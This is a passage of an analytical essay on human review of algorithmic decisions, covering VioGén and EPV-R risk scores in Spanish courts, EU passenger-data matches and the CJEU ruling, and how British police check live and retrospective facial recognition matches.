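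López Ossorio defends VioGén by saying there would be more violence without it. The government reports that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007. This may well be a real achievement, but the figures cover a whole system of follow-up visits, patrols and court orders. They do not measure what the score contributed, let alone what officers added by overriding it.

The 2019 revision offers indirect evidence on overrides. López Ossorio told AlgorithmWatch that after the ministry introduced the lethal-risk calculation, the number of high-risk cases almost doubled and extreme cases also rose. Either many of the old risk levels had been too low and officers had not raised enough of them by hand, or the new calculation overestimated the risk in many cases and officers had no power to lower it.

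### When a police score reaches a judge

A judge can order a man to stay away from a woman whatever the police have decided about patrols, so in principle the court is a second check on the score, although the judge also receives it. Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), the official guide to VioGén, stresses that the assessment is a probabilistic aid to decisions and never proves the facts reported.

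A VioGén risk rating can weigh heavily in court. The day after police assessed Escarraman, a judge refused her a restraining order, citing her rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. In 2018 another judge refused to bar a man in Castellón from seeing his two daughters, partly because police had rated the risk to their mother as low. The man killed both girls seven months later. In Hemid's case the judge did grant a restraining order, but her brother-in-law said that when he asked her lawyer for help, he was told the police wouldn't act because her score was low.

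The most detailed study of this step concerns the Basque police, who use a different tool, the EPV-R. It has 20 questions about the relationship, the violence and the two people involved. As in VioGén, officers can raise the result but never lower it. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* quotes a chief inspector, Oskar Fernandez, as saying that police normally increase the level, but the force does not record how often, so there is no Basque equivalent of the 95% figure.

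Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos (2022), in *Judging the algorithm*, found that judges receive the EPV-R result without an explanation of the answers behind it. One judge they interviewed had repeatedly tried and failed to find out what the score was based on. Officers can leave up to eight of the 20 questions unanswered, and the tool fills the gaps with averages. A result based on 12 answers looks the same to the judge as one based on 20.

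Accuracy figures would not help a judge much either. The developers tested the original version, the EPV, on 1,081 cases from 2005 and 2006, 269 of them involving severe violence. At their recommended threshold of 10 points out of 20, the tool missed more than half of the severe cases. Valdivia and colleagues argue for a lower threshold because, they argue, missing a severe case is worse than a false alarm. The table compares thresholds of 10 and 6 points, with the counts for 6 points calculated from the percentages they give.

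| Threshold | Severe cases found | Severe cases missed | Non-severe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 129 | 140 | 151 |
| 6 points | 224 | 45 | 444 |

Finding each additional severe case would therefore mean about three more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what police and courts do with a flag. A judge who sees only "low risk" cannot tell that someone has already decided how to weigh finding more severe cases against raising more false alarms.

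These numbers do not apply to the tool now in use, the EPV-R, which has a different scoring system and for which the developers did not publish equivalent results. The test also sorted men by the severity of violence already reported rather than by what they did next, and it used the same cases from which the developers had selected the questions. It therefore gives little indication of how many low scores in today's courtrooms are wrong.

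The word "low" can also mislead by itself. The developers built the tool using data on men already reported for violence, so "low" means low compared with those men. A judge might take it to mean that there is hardly any danger. The judge in the study explained that defence lawyers can encourage this reading by pointing out that "the police say the risk is low". This makes it seem that the police and the software each judged the risk to be low, although the officer may only have left the automatic result unchanged.

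Judges sometimes disagree with the tool's rating. In one case in the study, the tool gave a low rating to a man who had stalked his former wife and their daughter, ringing their bell and loitering near their home, but the judge ordered him to keep away. Julián García, a co-author who spent 14 years as an examining judge, described what seems to be the same case to AlgorithmWatch. He said the tool gives great weight to weapons and physical injuries, so he found it less reliable where there was no record of either. But examining judges may have only an hour to decide, and a study built around one judge's experience can't show how often others would have noticed that a rating was too low.

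VioGén's report is more useful in this respect because it shows whether each indicator was marked "yes", "no" or "not known". A judge who sees a low rating with many "not known" answers can ask, before relying on it, what the police failed to find out.

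## Airline passenger alerts reviewed before they reach police

Under EU law, when software matches an airline passenger with a wanted person or a suspicious pattern of travel, the match may not go to the police until somebody has reviewed it and found a reason to pass it on. Spanish police, by contrast, send VioGén's assessment to a judge and a prosecutor even if the officer doubts it.

The rule comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016), usually called the PNR Directive. A passenger name record (PNR) is an airline's file on a booking, with details such as the route, contact address, payment method and luggage. Authorities may use these records only against terrorism and serious crime. The Directive covers flights into and out of the EU, and countries can extend it to flights within the EU.

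### From the booking to the police

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), which reviews the Directive's first two years, describes the procedure:

1. The airline sends its records to a national office called the Passenger Information Unit, 24 to 48 hours before departure.
2. The unit's software compares every passenger with databases, such as lists of wanted people, and with criteria that the unit has set in advance.
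3. A member of staff reviews each match individually, "by non-automated means", to verify whether another authority needs to act.
4. The unit sends the cases that need action, one by one, to a "competent authority". This may be the police, customs or, in many countries, an intelligence service.
5. That authority decides what to do, for instance whether to question the passenger on arrival.

The police receive a match only if a reviewer passes it on, so an overworked unit will tend to miss suspects rather than send innocent passengers' details to the police. Staff can stop a match but not create one, because nobody looks at passengers the software did not flag unless an authority later asks for their records. VioGén's rule has the opposite bias, since Spanish officers can raise a risk level but not lower it.

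Most countries second staff from the police and other authorities that receive the matches to the unit that reviews them, so a seconded police officer may be deciding which matches the police see. The European Commission reports that these secondments have brought the unit and the authorities closer and helped them share experience.

A unit can also send data to its counterpart in another EU country without a request, if it considers the data "relevant and necessary" there. Some countries take a match with a watch list as a sign that the data are relevant abroad, while others have staff assess the relevance of each case. By 2020, many countries had never sent data without a request.

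### What the reviewer can check

A passenger who matches a database entry may only share a name with a wanted person. A date of birth will often show whether they are the same person, but airlines pass on only the data they have collected, which can be little more than a name and an itinerary. Dates of birth are usually missing for flights within the Schengen area, where most EU countries have abolished routine border checks.

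The criteria instead describe an abstract profile, such as someone who flies a route popular with drug traffickers, bought the ticket at the last moment and paid in cash. Other warning signs are luggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay, or a route that is longer and more expensive than necessary. One country created criteria after arresting some drug smugglers, and they later led to a previously unknown passenger carrying 4 kg of heroin.

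A reviewer can confirm that a passenger paid cash, but that is weak evidence that the passenger is a smuggler. Unless reviewers consult other sources, they have only the booking data that the software used. Staff probably catch more errors among database matches than among matches against criteria, but the European Commission gives only a combined figure for both.

### Four in five matches go no further

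| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers flagged by the software | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| Passengers still flagged after review | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| Share of matches removed by review | 84% | 81% |

The first two rows are the European Commission's figures, and the third is calculated from them. In 2019, the software flagged about 5,900 of every million passengers, and the units passed on about 1,100 of those. Many units were still connecting airlines and developing criteria, so the two years are not strictly comparable.

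If each match counts as a recommendation to inform the authorities, reviewers in the passenger units overrode 81% of these recommendations. In Allegheny County, by comparison, staff departed from the default in about 18% of cases. The passenger unit reviewers avoided the failure regulators fear most, which is approving everything the software produces.

It is harder to say whether they removed the right matches, because staff remove them for several reasons:

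| Reason for removing a match | Was the match wrong? |
|---|---|
| The passenger only shares a name with the wanted person | Yes |
| The record has too little information to confirm who the passenger is | Nobody knows |
| It is the right person, but the alert concerns an offence outside the Directive | No, but the unit may not pass it on |
| The booking fits the criteria, but the reviewer sees no grounds for suspicion | It depends on what the passenger was doing, which the unit may never learn |

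The second reason can account for many removals. One country told the European Commission that it had to discard a large majority of its matches because staff could not confirm the passengers' identities. Some of those passengers may well have been the people the police wanted.

The third reason is that some units search more widely than others. The Schengen Information System, a shared European database of people and objects that authorities are looking for, includes alerts about crimes too minor for the Directive. Some units search only the most relevant types of alert, while others search them all and rely on staff to remove the results they are not allowed to use. Searching all the alerts leads to a higher removal rate even if the reviewers are equally good. It also puts staff in an awkward position, because police officers usually have a duty to act when they come across an offence.

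Like any override rate, the removal rate does not show how often the software or the reviewers were wrong. If the reviewers made no mistakes in 2019, about 81% of the software's matches were wrong. But if half of the 5,900 matches per million passengers were correct, the reviewers, who passed on only 1,100, must have discarded at least 1,850 correct ones.

Showing that review reduced the number of errors would also prove little. Suppose that 4,720 of the 5,900 matches (80%) were wrong. Staff who discarded 81% of all matches at random would keep about 880 wrong ones and lose about 960 right ones, for a total of 1,840 errors, 61% fewer than without review. When most of a system's output is wrong, almost any filter reduces the total number of errors, so the test of the reviewers is how many correct matches they lose.

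The units often can't judge even the matches they pass on. In some countries the police tell them little about what happened next, citing confidentiality, data protection or unfinished investigations. In one country, the authorities believed they had no legal basis for giving feedback on individual cases. The agency in Allegheny County at least learns what its investigators find, whereas a passenger unit may learn nothing about the matches it removed or the ones it sent.

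The European Commission concludes that the systems deliver "targeted results" because only a small share of passengers are passed on to the authorities. A small share does not show that the authorities receive data on the right passengers. The Commission also acknowledges that the national statistics are not standardised and do not support "hard quantitative analysis", so it relies partly on success stories from national authorities.

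EDRi (2020), a network of digital-rights groups, called the lack of evidence in the review "appalling" and objected that the review seemed to rely solely on information from member states. In a letter about the review, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, contrasted the small number of case studies with the mass of data that the units process. The examples show that the system can find serious offenders, but not how many it misses or how often the police stop someone needlessly.

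### What the EU's highest court required

In 2017 the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human-rights group, challenged Belgium's passenger-data law in the country's Constitutional Court. That court then put ten questions to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), as Forget (2024) recounts in *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation*. The CJEU's 2022 judgment, *Ligue des droits humains*, left the EU's passenger-data directive in force but interpreted it much more narrowly than many governments had.

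The Court drew on the 2020 figures and said that at least five in six of the people identified by software were wrong matches. This is slightly too high for 2019, when 81% of matches were removed. More importantly, the Court counted every removed match as a software mistake, when some were correct matches that staff could not confirm or were not allowed to use.

The judges did not think that so many errors made the system unsuitable for fighting crime, but they held that its suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check. This is somewhat circular, because the Court accepts the software on the strength of the same reviewers whose rejections are the evidence that it was usually wrong. The figures include no independent test of the reviewers' decisions.

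This resembles the problem Green warns about, where a human check makes a faulty tool acceptable. Unlike many of the policies he criticises, the judgment also restricts the tool. Units may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that authorities are looking for, and those databases must concern terrorism or serious crime linked to air travel. Units must also update their criteria regularly to reduce false matches.

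As for the review itself, the Court requires several things:

- **No decision by software alone.** As under the Law Enforcement Directive, authorities may not take an adverse decision only because of an automated match. The European Commission gives extra checks at the airport as an example of an adverse effect.
- **Objective criteria.** According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, countries must give staff clear and precise criteria for verifying a match.
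- **Records.** Units must document their reviews and monitor their own work, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, and the reviewer's conclusion takes precedence over the software's.
- **Resources.** Units need enough staff and equipment to carry out the reviews.

The EDPB's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) sets out the test for passing on a match. After the review, the unit must have something that could justify a *reasonable suspicion* that the passenger is involved in terrorism or serious crime. The reviewer must also check that the offence has at least an indirect link with air travel, such as flying somewhere to prepare a crime or escape prosecution, and an officer's hunch is not enough to establish that link.

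Whether there is reasonable suspicion is a far more definite question than whether human involvement was "meaningful", the word used in the general rules on automated decisions. The test is also hard to meet when an alert comes from a match with criteria, because a cash payment and a popular smuggling route are doubtful grounds for reasonable suspicion by themselves. A reviewer who applies the test strictly will often need evidence from outside the booking.

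Reviewers must also exclude discriminatory results. This is difficult one match at a time, because a single match can look reasonable even if the criteria mostly pick out people of one ethnic group. Somebody would have to compare many matches, but the units are supposed to delete data about race and religion. Good records would help, particularly if staff noted why they removed each match. Those notes would also make the removal rate easier to interpret.

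The Court rejected the use of self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human intervention or review. It reasoned that it might be impossible to understand why such a program had produced a match, which would make the individual review pointless. The ban's wording covers software that keeps changing, but the reasoning seems to apply equally to a fixed model that nobody can explain. The Allegheny and Colorado agencies gave staff scores without a full explanation and relied on the staff to use other information well. For passenger data, the Court expects the reviewer to be able to understand why the system produced a match.

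Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work so that they can decide whether to go to court, although the authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. If a case reaches court, the judges must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk. Such a case could expose a match that staff wrongly passed on, but not one they wrongly discarded, because nobody would have a reason to complain.

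When an authority asks the unit for a passenger's stored records, the judgment requires a court or an independent administrative authority to approve the disclosure beforehand, except in urgent cases. The EDPB adds that an independent officer inside the investigating authority cannot give this approval. An automated match needs only the approval of the unit's own staff, even though it may concern someone no investigator had suspected.

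### What member states have changed

By 2020, every participating country already required the individual review by law. The judgment set a higher standard for that review. In March 2025 the EDPB said that some countries had begun to adapt to the judgment but there was still a "substantial lack of implementation efforts". It reissued the statement in July 2026 with only an editorial change to a footnote, so its assessment dates from 2025.

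The early discussions focused on which flights governments could still monitor. The Court had ruled that, without a genuine terrorist threat, a country may not collect data on all flights within the EU and must select particular routes, travel patterns or airports. In a 2022 discussion paper, the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, put flights within the EU first on its list of issues and said there were strong operational reasons to keep covering them. That November, according to Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*, members of the European Parliament worried that governments were trying to get round the judgment, and the Commission replied that governments wanted to comply.

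Belgium, where the case began, drafted a new law to implement the judgment. The Brussels lawyer Forget thinks the draft adopts a "particularly flexible interpretation" of the Court's ruling.

Better data may do more to improve the quality of review. A newer EU law, Regulation (EU) 2025/13, governs the collection of *advance passenger information* for police purposes. This is the basic information in a travel document, including the date of birth, which reviewers have often lacked. With it, software could rule out many namesakes before anyone looked at them, and staff could confirm more of the remaining matches. The removal rate should then fall because reviewers would be receiving better matches, although it could look as if they had become less critical.

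## Live facial recognition alerts on the street

Live facial recognition software compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a list of people the police are looking for. Reviewers have much less time to look into a match than staff in passenger units, who receive airline records a day or two before departure. Anyone the software picks out may have disappeared into the crowd before a reviewer has decided what to do.

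### From the watchlist to the identity check

Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, describe how London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) used the technology:

1. Officers compile a watchlist of photographs from police databases.
2. A camera films passers-by, and software measures the features of each face.
3. The software gives each face a similarity score against the photographs on the list.
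4. If a score reaches a threshold that the police have set, the software sends an alert with the two pictures.
5. An operator in a control room or van compares the pictures, then dismisses the alert or radios a description to officers nearby.
6. Those officers find the person and check their identity, usually from a document or with a mobile fingerprint scanner.

With a lower threshold, the system finds more of the people on the watchlist but produces more false alerts. The watchlist can include suspects, people wanted by the courts, missing people and people who pose a risk to themselves or others, according to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

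If the operator does not act on an alert, the person flagged should be able to walk on. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), at least two people in South Wales, one of them a police officer, must decide to act on a match before anyone intervenes. But the officer on the street normally hears about a match because the operator has already accepted it, so the second decision is hardly independent.

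How long the operator has to compare the pictures depends on where those officers stand. At Stratford in 2018 they stood beside the cameras, so anyone who triggered an alert walked past them within a few seconds. Moving the officers further away gives the operator longer, but makes it easier to lose the person.

### What a wrong stop costs

The identity check usually exposes a wrong match, but only after police have stopped an innocent person. South West Londoner reported that officers held one such person, Shaun Thompson, for 30 minutes, demanded fingerprint scans and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents. He brought a legal challenge. The High Court has since found that the Met's policy complies with human-rights law, as a motion in the London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) noted.

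In Romford in February 2019, one of the Essex researchers watched five plainclothes officers surround a 14-year-old in school uniform and lead him by the wrists into a side street. He was visibly distressed, and he was not the person on the watchlist. During the same trials, officers could arrest someone who refused a fingerprint scan and take them to a police station to identify them.

The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* states that nobody has ever been arrested as a result of a false alert. Whether this is true depends on what "as a result" means. In Soho in December 2018, officers stopped someone after a wrong match, and a fingerprint scan showed that the person was wanted for an offence unrelated to the watchlist. The officers made an arrest, which would not have happened then without the false alert.

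The Met is also testing a phone app that compares a person's face with about a million custody photographs, according to LBC's *Facial recognition tech now on police phones*. If officers used the app to confirm a live alert, they would be checking one face match with another, and a close resemblance could cause a false match in both.

### What officers did with 42 alerts

Fussey and Murray observed the last six of the Met's ten trial deployments, from June 2018 to February 2019. They sat in the control rooms and followed each alert to its outcome. They analysed 42 of the software's 46 alerts, excluding three that came before officers were ready and one repeat.

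| What happened | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Officers rejected the match | 16 | 38% of 42 alerts |
| Officers judged it credible | 26 | 62% of 42 alerts |
| – but lost the person in the crowd | 4 | 15% of 26 |
| – stopped the person, who was the wrong one | 14 | 64% of 22 stops |
| – stopped the person, who was the right one | 8 | 36% of 22 stops |

Nearly two in three stops were therefore mistakes that officers had looked at and approved. With only 22 stops, the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 43% to 80%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the alerts came from six deployments with changing teams and equipment.

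The error-catching rate is harder to work out because nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whose matches officers rejected. If all 16 rejections were correct, officers caught 16 of at least 30 wrong matches, or 53% at most. Several rejections were clearly right, since the two pictures showed people of different sexes or ethnicities, but in other cases officers may have let a wanted person go.

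The last deployment allowed a rare test of such rejections. Officers on the street received the alerts on handheld devices at the same time as the control room, and they sometimes stopped people whom the control room had ruled out. By Fussey and Murray's account, they stopped three people who had been wrongly matched, including the schoolboy, although the control room appears from their log to have been too busy to assess one of these matches. They also stopped one person who had been correctly matched, which led to an arrest. On this count, the control room was right to reject three of the four matches. Four cases are far too few to give a false override rate, but they show that operators dismissed at least one person the police were looking for.

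The street officers never rejected a match that the control room had accepted. They overturned only decisions not to act, so their review added stops and prevented none. The control room also leaned towards intervening. When its officers disagreed about one match in Romford, they adopted a policy of intervening whenever opinion was split, which reversed the default for doubtful cases.

Officers seem to have improved with practice. They accepted all five alerts at Stratford, all of which were wrong, but rejected 16 of 37 at Soho and Romford. At a briefing on the first day in Stratford, an officer described the system as "100% effective in spotting those uploaded". Even if true, this would have meant only that the software never missed anyone on the list, not that its alerts were usually right.

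Poor conditions also led to bad decisions. The radios and tablets once failed in Soho, so an operator left the van to chase a man himself after a very quick look at the two images. It was the wrong man, and a later review found important differences between the images.

A higher threshold might have filtered the alerts better than the officers did. The threshold used was 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. At Soho and Romford, all nine people wrongly stopped had scores of 0.60 or less, while six of the eight correct matches scored at least 0.61. A threshold of 0.61 would have left seven alerts there, six of them correct and one that officers rejected and nobody verified. It would have prevented every known wrong stop at those sites without requiring anyone to judge a face in a few seconds. But it would also have missed two people on the list, and it is chosen with hindsight to fit 37 alerts.

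Neither a threshold nor an operator can catch mistakes in the watchlist. Two of the eight correct matches relied on outdated records. The courts had already dealt with one man, and officers let him go. They arrested the other person for a lesser offence.

### Errors per face and errors per alert

According to South West Londoner, the Met's false alert rate fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. These figures must be shares of alerts, because a system that misidentified 87.5% of the people it scanned would be unusable.

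Many police forces calculate their error rate by dividing false alerts by the number of faces scanned. In a 2026 trial, Western Australia Police scanned more than 905,000 faces and received 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect, according to *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review. The force published an error rate of 0.0009%. As a share of alerts, the error rate was 3.8%, about 4,000 times as high.

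| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | False alerts per face | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, 2026 trial | Over 905,000 | 8 | About 1 in 113,000 | 3.8% |
| Met, 2025 | Over 3 million | 12 | About 1 in 250,000 | 0.56% |
| British Transport Police pilot | Over 330,000 | 1 | About 1 in 330,000 | 100% |

The error rate per face measures how likely the software is to mistake a passer-by for someone on the list, while an officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the error rate per alert. A system can have a low rate per face and a high rate per alert. The British Transport Police's pilot at London stations had the lowest error rate per face in the table, but its only alert was wrong, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The share of wrong alerts depends heavily on how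 many wanted people walk past.

Other British forces also report very few mistakes. Greater Manchester Police counts one misidentification in more than a million scans, according to Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition*. At a carnival in August 2026, the force had 34 alerts, made 11 arrests and, it says, misidentified no one. Most of the other alerts concerned registered sex offenders, whose conditions officers checked, and people allegedly known to carry knives. An alert can therefore identify the right person without giving police grounds to arrest them. Western Australia's policy states that an alert alone gives no grounds for arrest.

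Neither rate measures the reviewer's decisions, because each would be the same whether the operators in Western Australia had dismissed all eight false alerts or sent officers to respond to all eight.

The number of false alerts that ended in a stop helps show how often officers catch the software's errors. The Met had ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, and police did not stop the person in four of them, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* adds that officers spoke briefly to the other six people. Officers therefore caught at most 40% of the errors, and fewer if they simply failed to find some of the four people. With only ten cases, the data are compatible with a true rate of about 17% to 69%. They give no sign that operators have become better at spotting wrong matches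 since 2019, even though the software now sends them far fewer.

These figures leave out the false override rate, the share of correct alerts that operators wrongly dismiss, which matters more as the software improves. If 0.56% of alerts are wrong, an operator who dismisses 1% of the correct ones makes more errors than there are false alerts to catch. This doesn't justify abolishing the check, because stopping an innocent person can't be undone, while police may get another chance to find a wanted person they missed.

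Operators also cannot do anything about people on the watchlist whom the software fails to recognise. In laboratory tests cited by the Home Office, the software used by the Met and South Wales Police had an 89% chance of finding someone on the list.

### The human check in *Bridges*

Edward Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner in Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition with support from the rights group Liberty. One of his arguments was that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how a policy might affect people of different races and sexes. He said the force had never found out whether its software was biased.

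The lower court rejected this argument in 2019, partly because an officer reviewed every match before anyone acted on it. It called this "an important failsafe". In 2020 the Court of Appeal disagreed, and gave three reasons:

- The duty concerns the process a public body follows before and while it uses a policy. Whether individual decisions turn out well is a separate matter.
- People also make mistakes, especially in identifying strangers. Judges in criminal trials have to warn juries about this.
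- The check did not address the complaint, which was that the force had not obtained information about possible bias in the software.

The third reason applies well beyond facial recognition. An operator sees one pair of pictures at a time and can reject an obvious mismatch, but cannot tell from a single pair whether the software makes more mistakes about women or black people. The force would not learn this from the operator's decisions even if every one were correct.

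The force's own figures had the same limitation. An officer had examined 290 alerts from 2017 and 2018, of which 82 were true and 208 false. The share of alerts that were false was 66% for men and 82% for women, and many of the false alerts for women came from two faces on the watchlist that resembled a lot of people. The officer saw no bias, but the judges replied that the figures covered only people who had triggered alerts. To test for bias, one would have to know the sex and race of everyone the cameras had scanned, and the force deleted those people's data almost immediately to protect their privacy. The Court found that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased, but did not find that it was.

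The same missing information makes recent London figures hard to interpret. Eight of the Met's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 concerned black people, but the percentage of people passing the cameras who were black is unknown. If it was 40%, and the software was equally likely to misidentify anyone, eight or more of ten false alerts would concern black people only about 1% of the time. The make-up of the watchlist also affects the result. The Home Office relies instead on the laboratory tests, which found no statistically significant differences by age, sex or ethnicity at the settings police use. These tests assess the software separately, as *Bridges* called for, but they cannot show whether operators scrutinise some people's matches less carefully than others'.

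### Fixed cameras and a distant operator

From October 2025 to March 2026 the Met ran a pilot in Croydon, south London, with cameras mounted on lampposts and other street furniture instead of a van. There were 15 cameras at two locations, according to Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026). Officers still patrolled nearby during each of the 24 operations, but the operators watched the pictures remotely. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests. There was one false alert, and officers stopped the person before realising the mistake.

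The Met says the system otherwise works as it does from a van, but working remotely changes what an operator can do. In Soho in 2018, one officer ran out of the van after a man while a colleague was still comparing the pictures and coming to doubt the match. The match was correct, but the comparison had not affected whether police stopped him. A remote operator cannot join the chase, which may keep comparing the pictures separate from stopping the person. But the operator also cannot step outside to look at the person, and depends entirely on a radio or data link to call officers off.

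The officer on the street therefore becomes the only reviewer who can compare the photograph with the person's actual face. This second check would be valuable if officers used it to reject matches, but in Fussey and Murray's study, street officers never rejected a match that the control room had accepted. The Met's Croydon results do not include how many alerts the remote operators dismissed or how long they took. A regulator's audit found that the Met did not refresh its live facial recognition training or officially record who had completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

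The Met plans to install similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). In December 2018, a Met alert there showed only a man's face and the link to officers' tablets failed, so the operators had to ask colleagues in a packed Leicester Square to look for a man in his twenties with blond hair, and nobody found him.

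## Facial recognition searches after a crime

Police who search stored photographs after a crime may have days to check a match, whereas an operator watching a street camera has only seconds before the person walks away. In that time, police can find out where the suspect was when the crime happened, speak to witnesses or wait for fingerprint results. The extra time protects an innocent person only if police use it to look for other evidence rather than to compare the same two faces again.

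British police call these searches *retrospective facial recognition*. UK law-enforcement bodies request more than 300,000 a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Trained officers have been able to search the Police National Database this way since 2013.

### From the CCTV image to the arrest

The Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* describes most of the route:

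1. An investigator obtains a picture of the person they want to identify, called the *probe image*, from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media.
2. A trained operator runs it against custody photographs, which police take when they arrest someone.
3. The software lists the most similar photographs.
4. The operator compares them with the probe image and decides whether any shows the same person.
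5. If one does, an investigating officer reviews the match and looks for *corroboration*, meaning evidence from a source other than the software that supports the same conclusion.
6. The officer decides whether to make an arrest.

If the operator rejects every candidate, the search ends. This seems to be the usual outcome in Scotland, where the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches or leads from 4,006 searches, about 2%. That count does not show how many of the 81 identified the right person.

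The Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. If the offender's photograph is not among them, the best match a search can return is the innocent person in the database who looks most like him.

Candidates have to reach a similarity threshold, and police leaders have disagreed over where to set it. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software for the Home Office, measuring its accuracy and whether it worked equally well for different groups of people (NPL, 2025). Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that, at certain settings, it produced false positives for 5.5% of black faces and 4.0% of Asian faces, but only 0.04% of white faces. In response, the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which reduced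 false positives but also successful matches. It told chief constables about the change in November 2024, then lowered the threshold again later that month after complaints from police users. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes these complaints as lobbying.

The threshold affects how many wrong candidates the operator has to reject. If the software returns more wrong candidates for black and Asian faces, an operator who checks all candidates equally carefully will still pass on more wrong matches for those groups.

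### Why a second look at the faces adds little

Under the official procedure, both the operator and the investigating officer review the match. The second review's value as a safeguard depends on whether the two people make different mistakes.

In this invented example, 100 searches each produce one leading candidate, and half of the candidates are the right person. The operator accepts 90% of the right candidates and 30% of the wrong ones. The table shows what remains after three kinds of second check.

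| Stage | Right people left | Wrong people left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's candidates | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After the operator | 45 | 15 | 25% |
| Then an investigator whom the same lookalikes mislead | 45 | 15 | 25% |
| Then an equally good investigator whose mistakes are unrelated to the operator's | 40.5 | 4.5 | 10% |
| Then a check of phone records that place 90% of the right people near the scene, and 2% of the wrong ones | 40.5 | 0.3 | Under 1% |

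Real investigators probably fall between the third and fourth rows, because a lookalike who misleads one reviewer tends to mislead the other. The EU's two-person rule would have the same problem. Phone records are a much better check because an innocent man's resemblance to a burglar has no effect on where his phone was.

Some facts that might reassure an officer add little evidence that the candidate is the right person. A previous arrest for burglary makes him only slightly more likely to be the right person, because everyone whose custody photograph the software searched has been arrested for something. It would be much stronger evidence if police had come across his name in some other way. A matching age, build or ethnicity also adds little, because an officer could already see much of this in the photograph.

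A witness who identifies the suspect can also be responding to the same resemblance that the software found. Police often show a witness a photograph of the suspect among photographs of other people who fit the same general description. Suppose a witness picks out a real offender 60% of the time, and an innocent suspect only 10% of the time because he looks no more like the offender than the others do. Being picked then multiplies the odds that the suspect is guilty by six. But facial recognition software searches millions of faces for the one most like the offender's, so an innocent suspect it finds may closely resemble the offender. If the witness would pick that suspect 40% of the time, being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Even an honest and confident identification would then add very little to the evidence from the software's match.

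Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after software matched his driving-licence photograph with a still of a man stealing watches from a shop. As The New York Times reported in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020), police showed a security contractor six photographs, including his, and she picked him. She hadn't witnessed the theft and had seen the thief only in the shop's video, so she was comparing Williams with the same footage the software had used.

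### Experiments on people who check face matches

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested people on a task close to that of a police operator. They gave participants shortlists of passport photographs that software had selected as similar to a target face. Participants made mistakes on more than half of the searches for adults and more than 60% of those for children. These results were notably worse than in earlier studies of matching unfamiliar faces. One likely reason is that the software fills the list with lookalikes.

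White and colleagues then tested passport officers who used the system every day and found them no more accurate than students. Specialist facial examiners, who had far more intensive training, were 20 percentage points more accurate. Knowing that an operator is trained is therefore of little use without knowing what the training was, and years of practice may not help if nobody tells operators which of their matches were wrong.

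*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested how an earlier decision affects people comparing faces. Its 376 volunteers rated how similar pairs of faces were, some after seeing a label stating that a computer or a person had judged the pair to be the same or different. The labels shifted ratings by a full step on the scale by changing how much similarity volunteers required before calling two faces a match. Volunteers were still examining the faces, since they could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as they could without labels.

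The label had the same effect whether it came from a computer or a person, even though the volunteers said they trusted people less at this task. Investigating officers hear that an operator has already confirmed a match, so warning them that software makes mistakes may not make them any less likely to defer to that colleague.

Neither study shows whether people using the software do better than the software alone. *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2023) tested this in five experiments. Participants judged whether pairs of faces matched, with advice from a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time. They did better with the advice than without it, but consistently worse than if they had accepted all of it. In one version, the system made mistakes only on easy pairs, which unaided people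 had judged with more than 89% accuracy. Participants still often failed to correct these mistakes, and they overruled many of the system's correct answers.

The participants were judging single pairs of photographs in an experiment, so a wrong answer could not lead to an arrest. An investigator with a real suspect might take more care, or might be under pressure to close the case. The system was also right far more often than a police search is likely to be, because the offender may not be in the police database. Discarding the software's candidates would therefore do less damage in a real investigation. I would still not rely on a second officer comparing two photographs to prevent a wrongful arrest.

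### What British inspectors found

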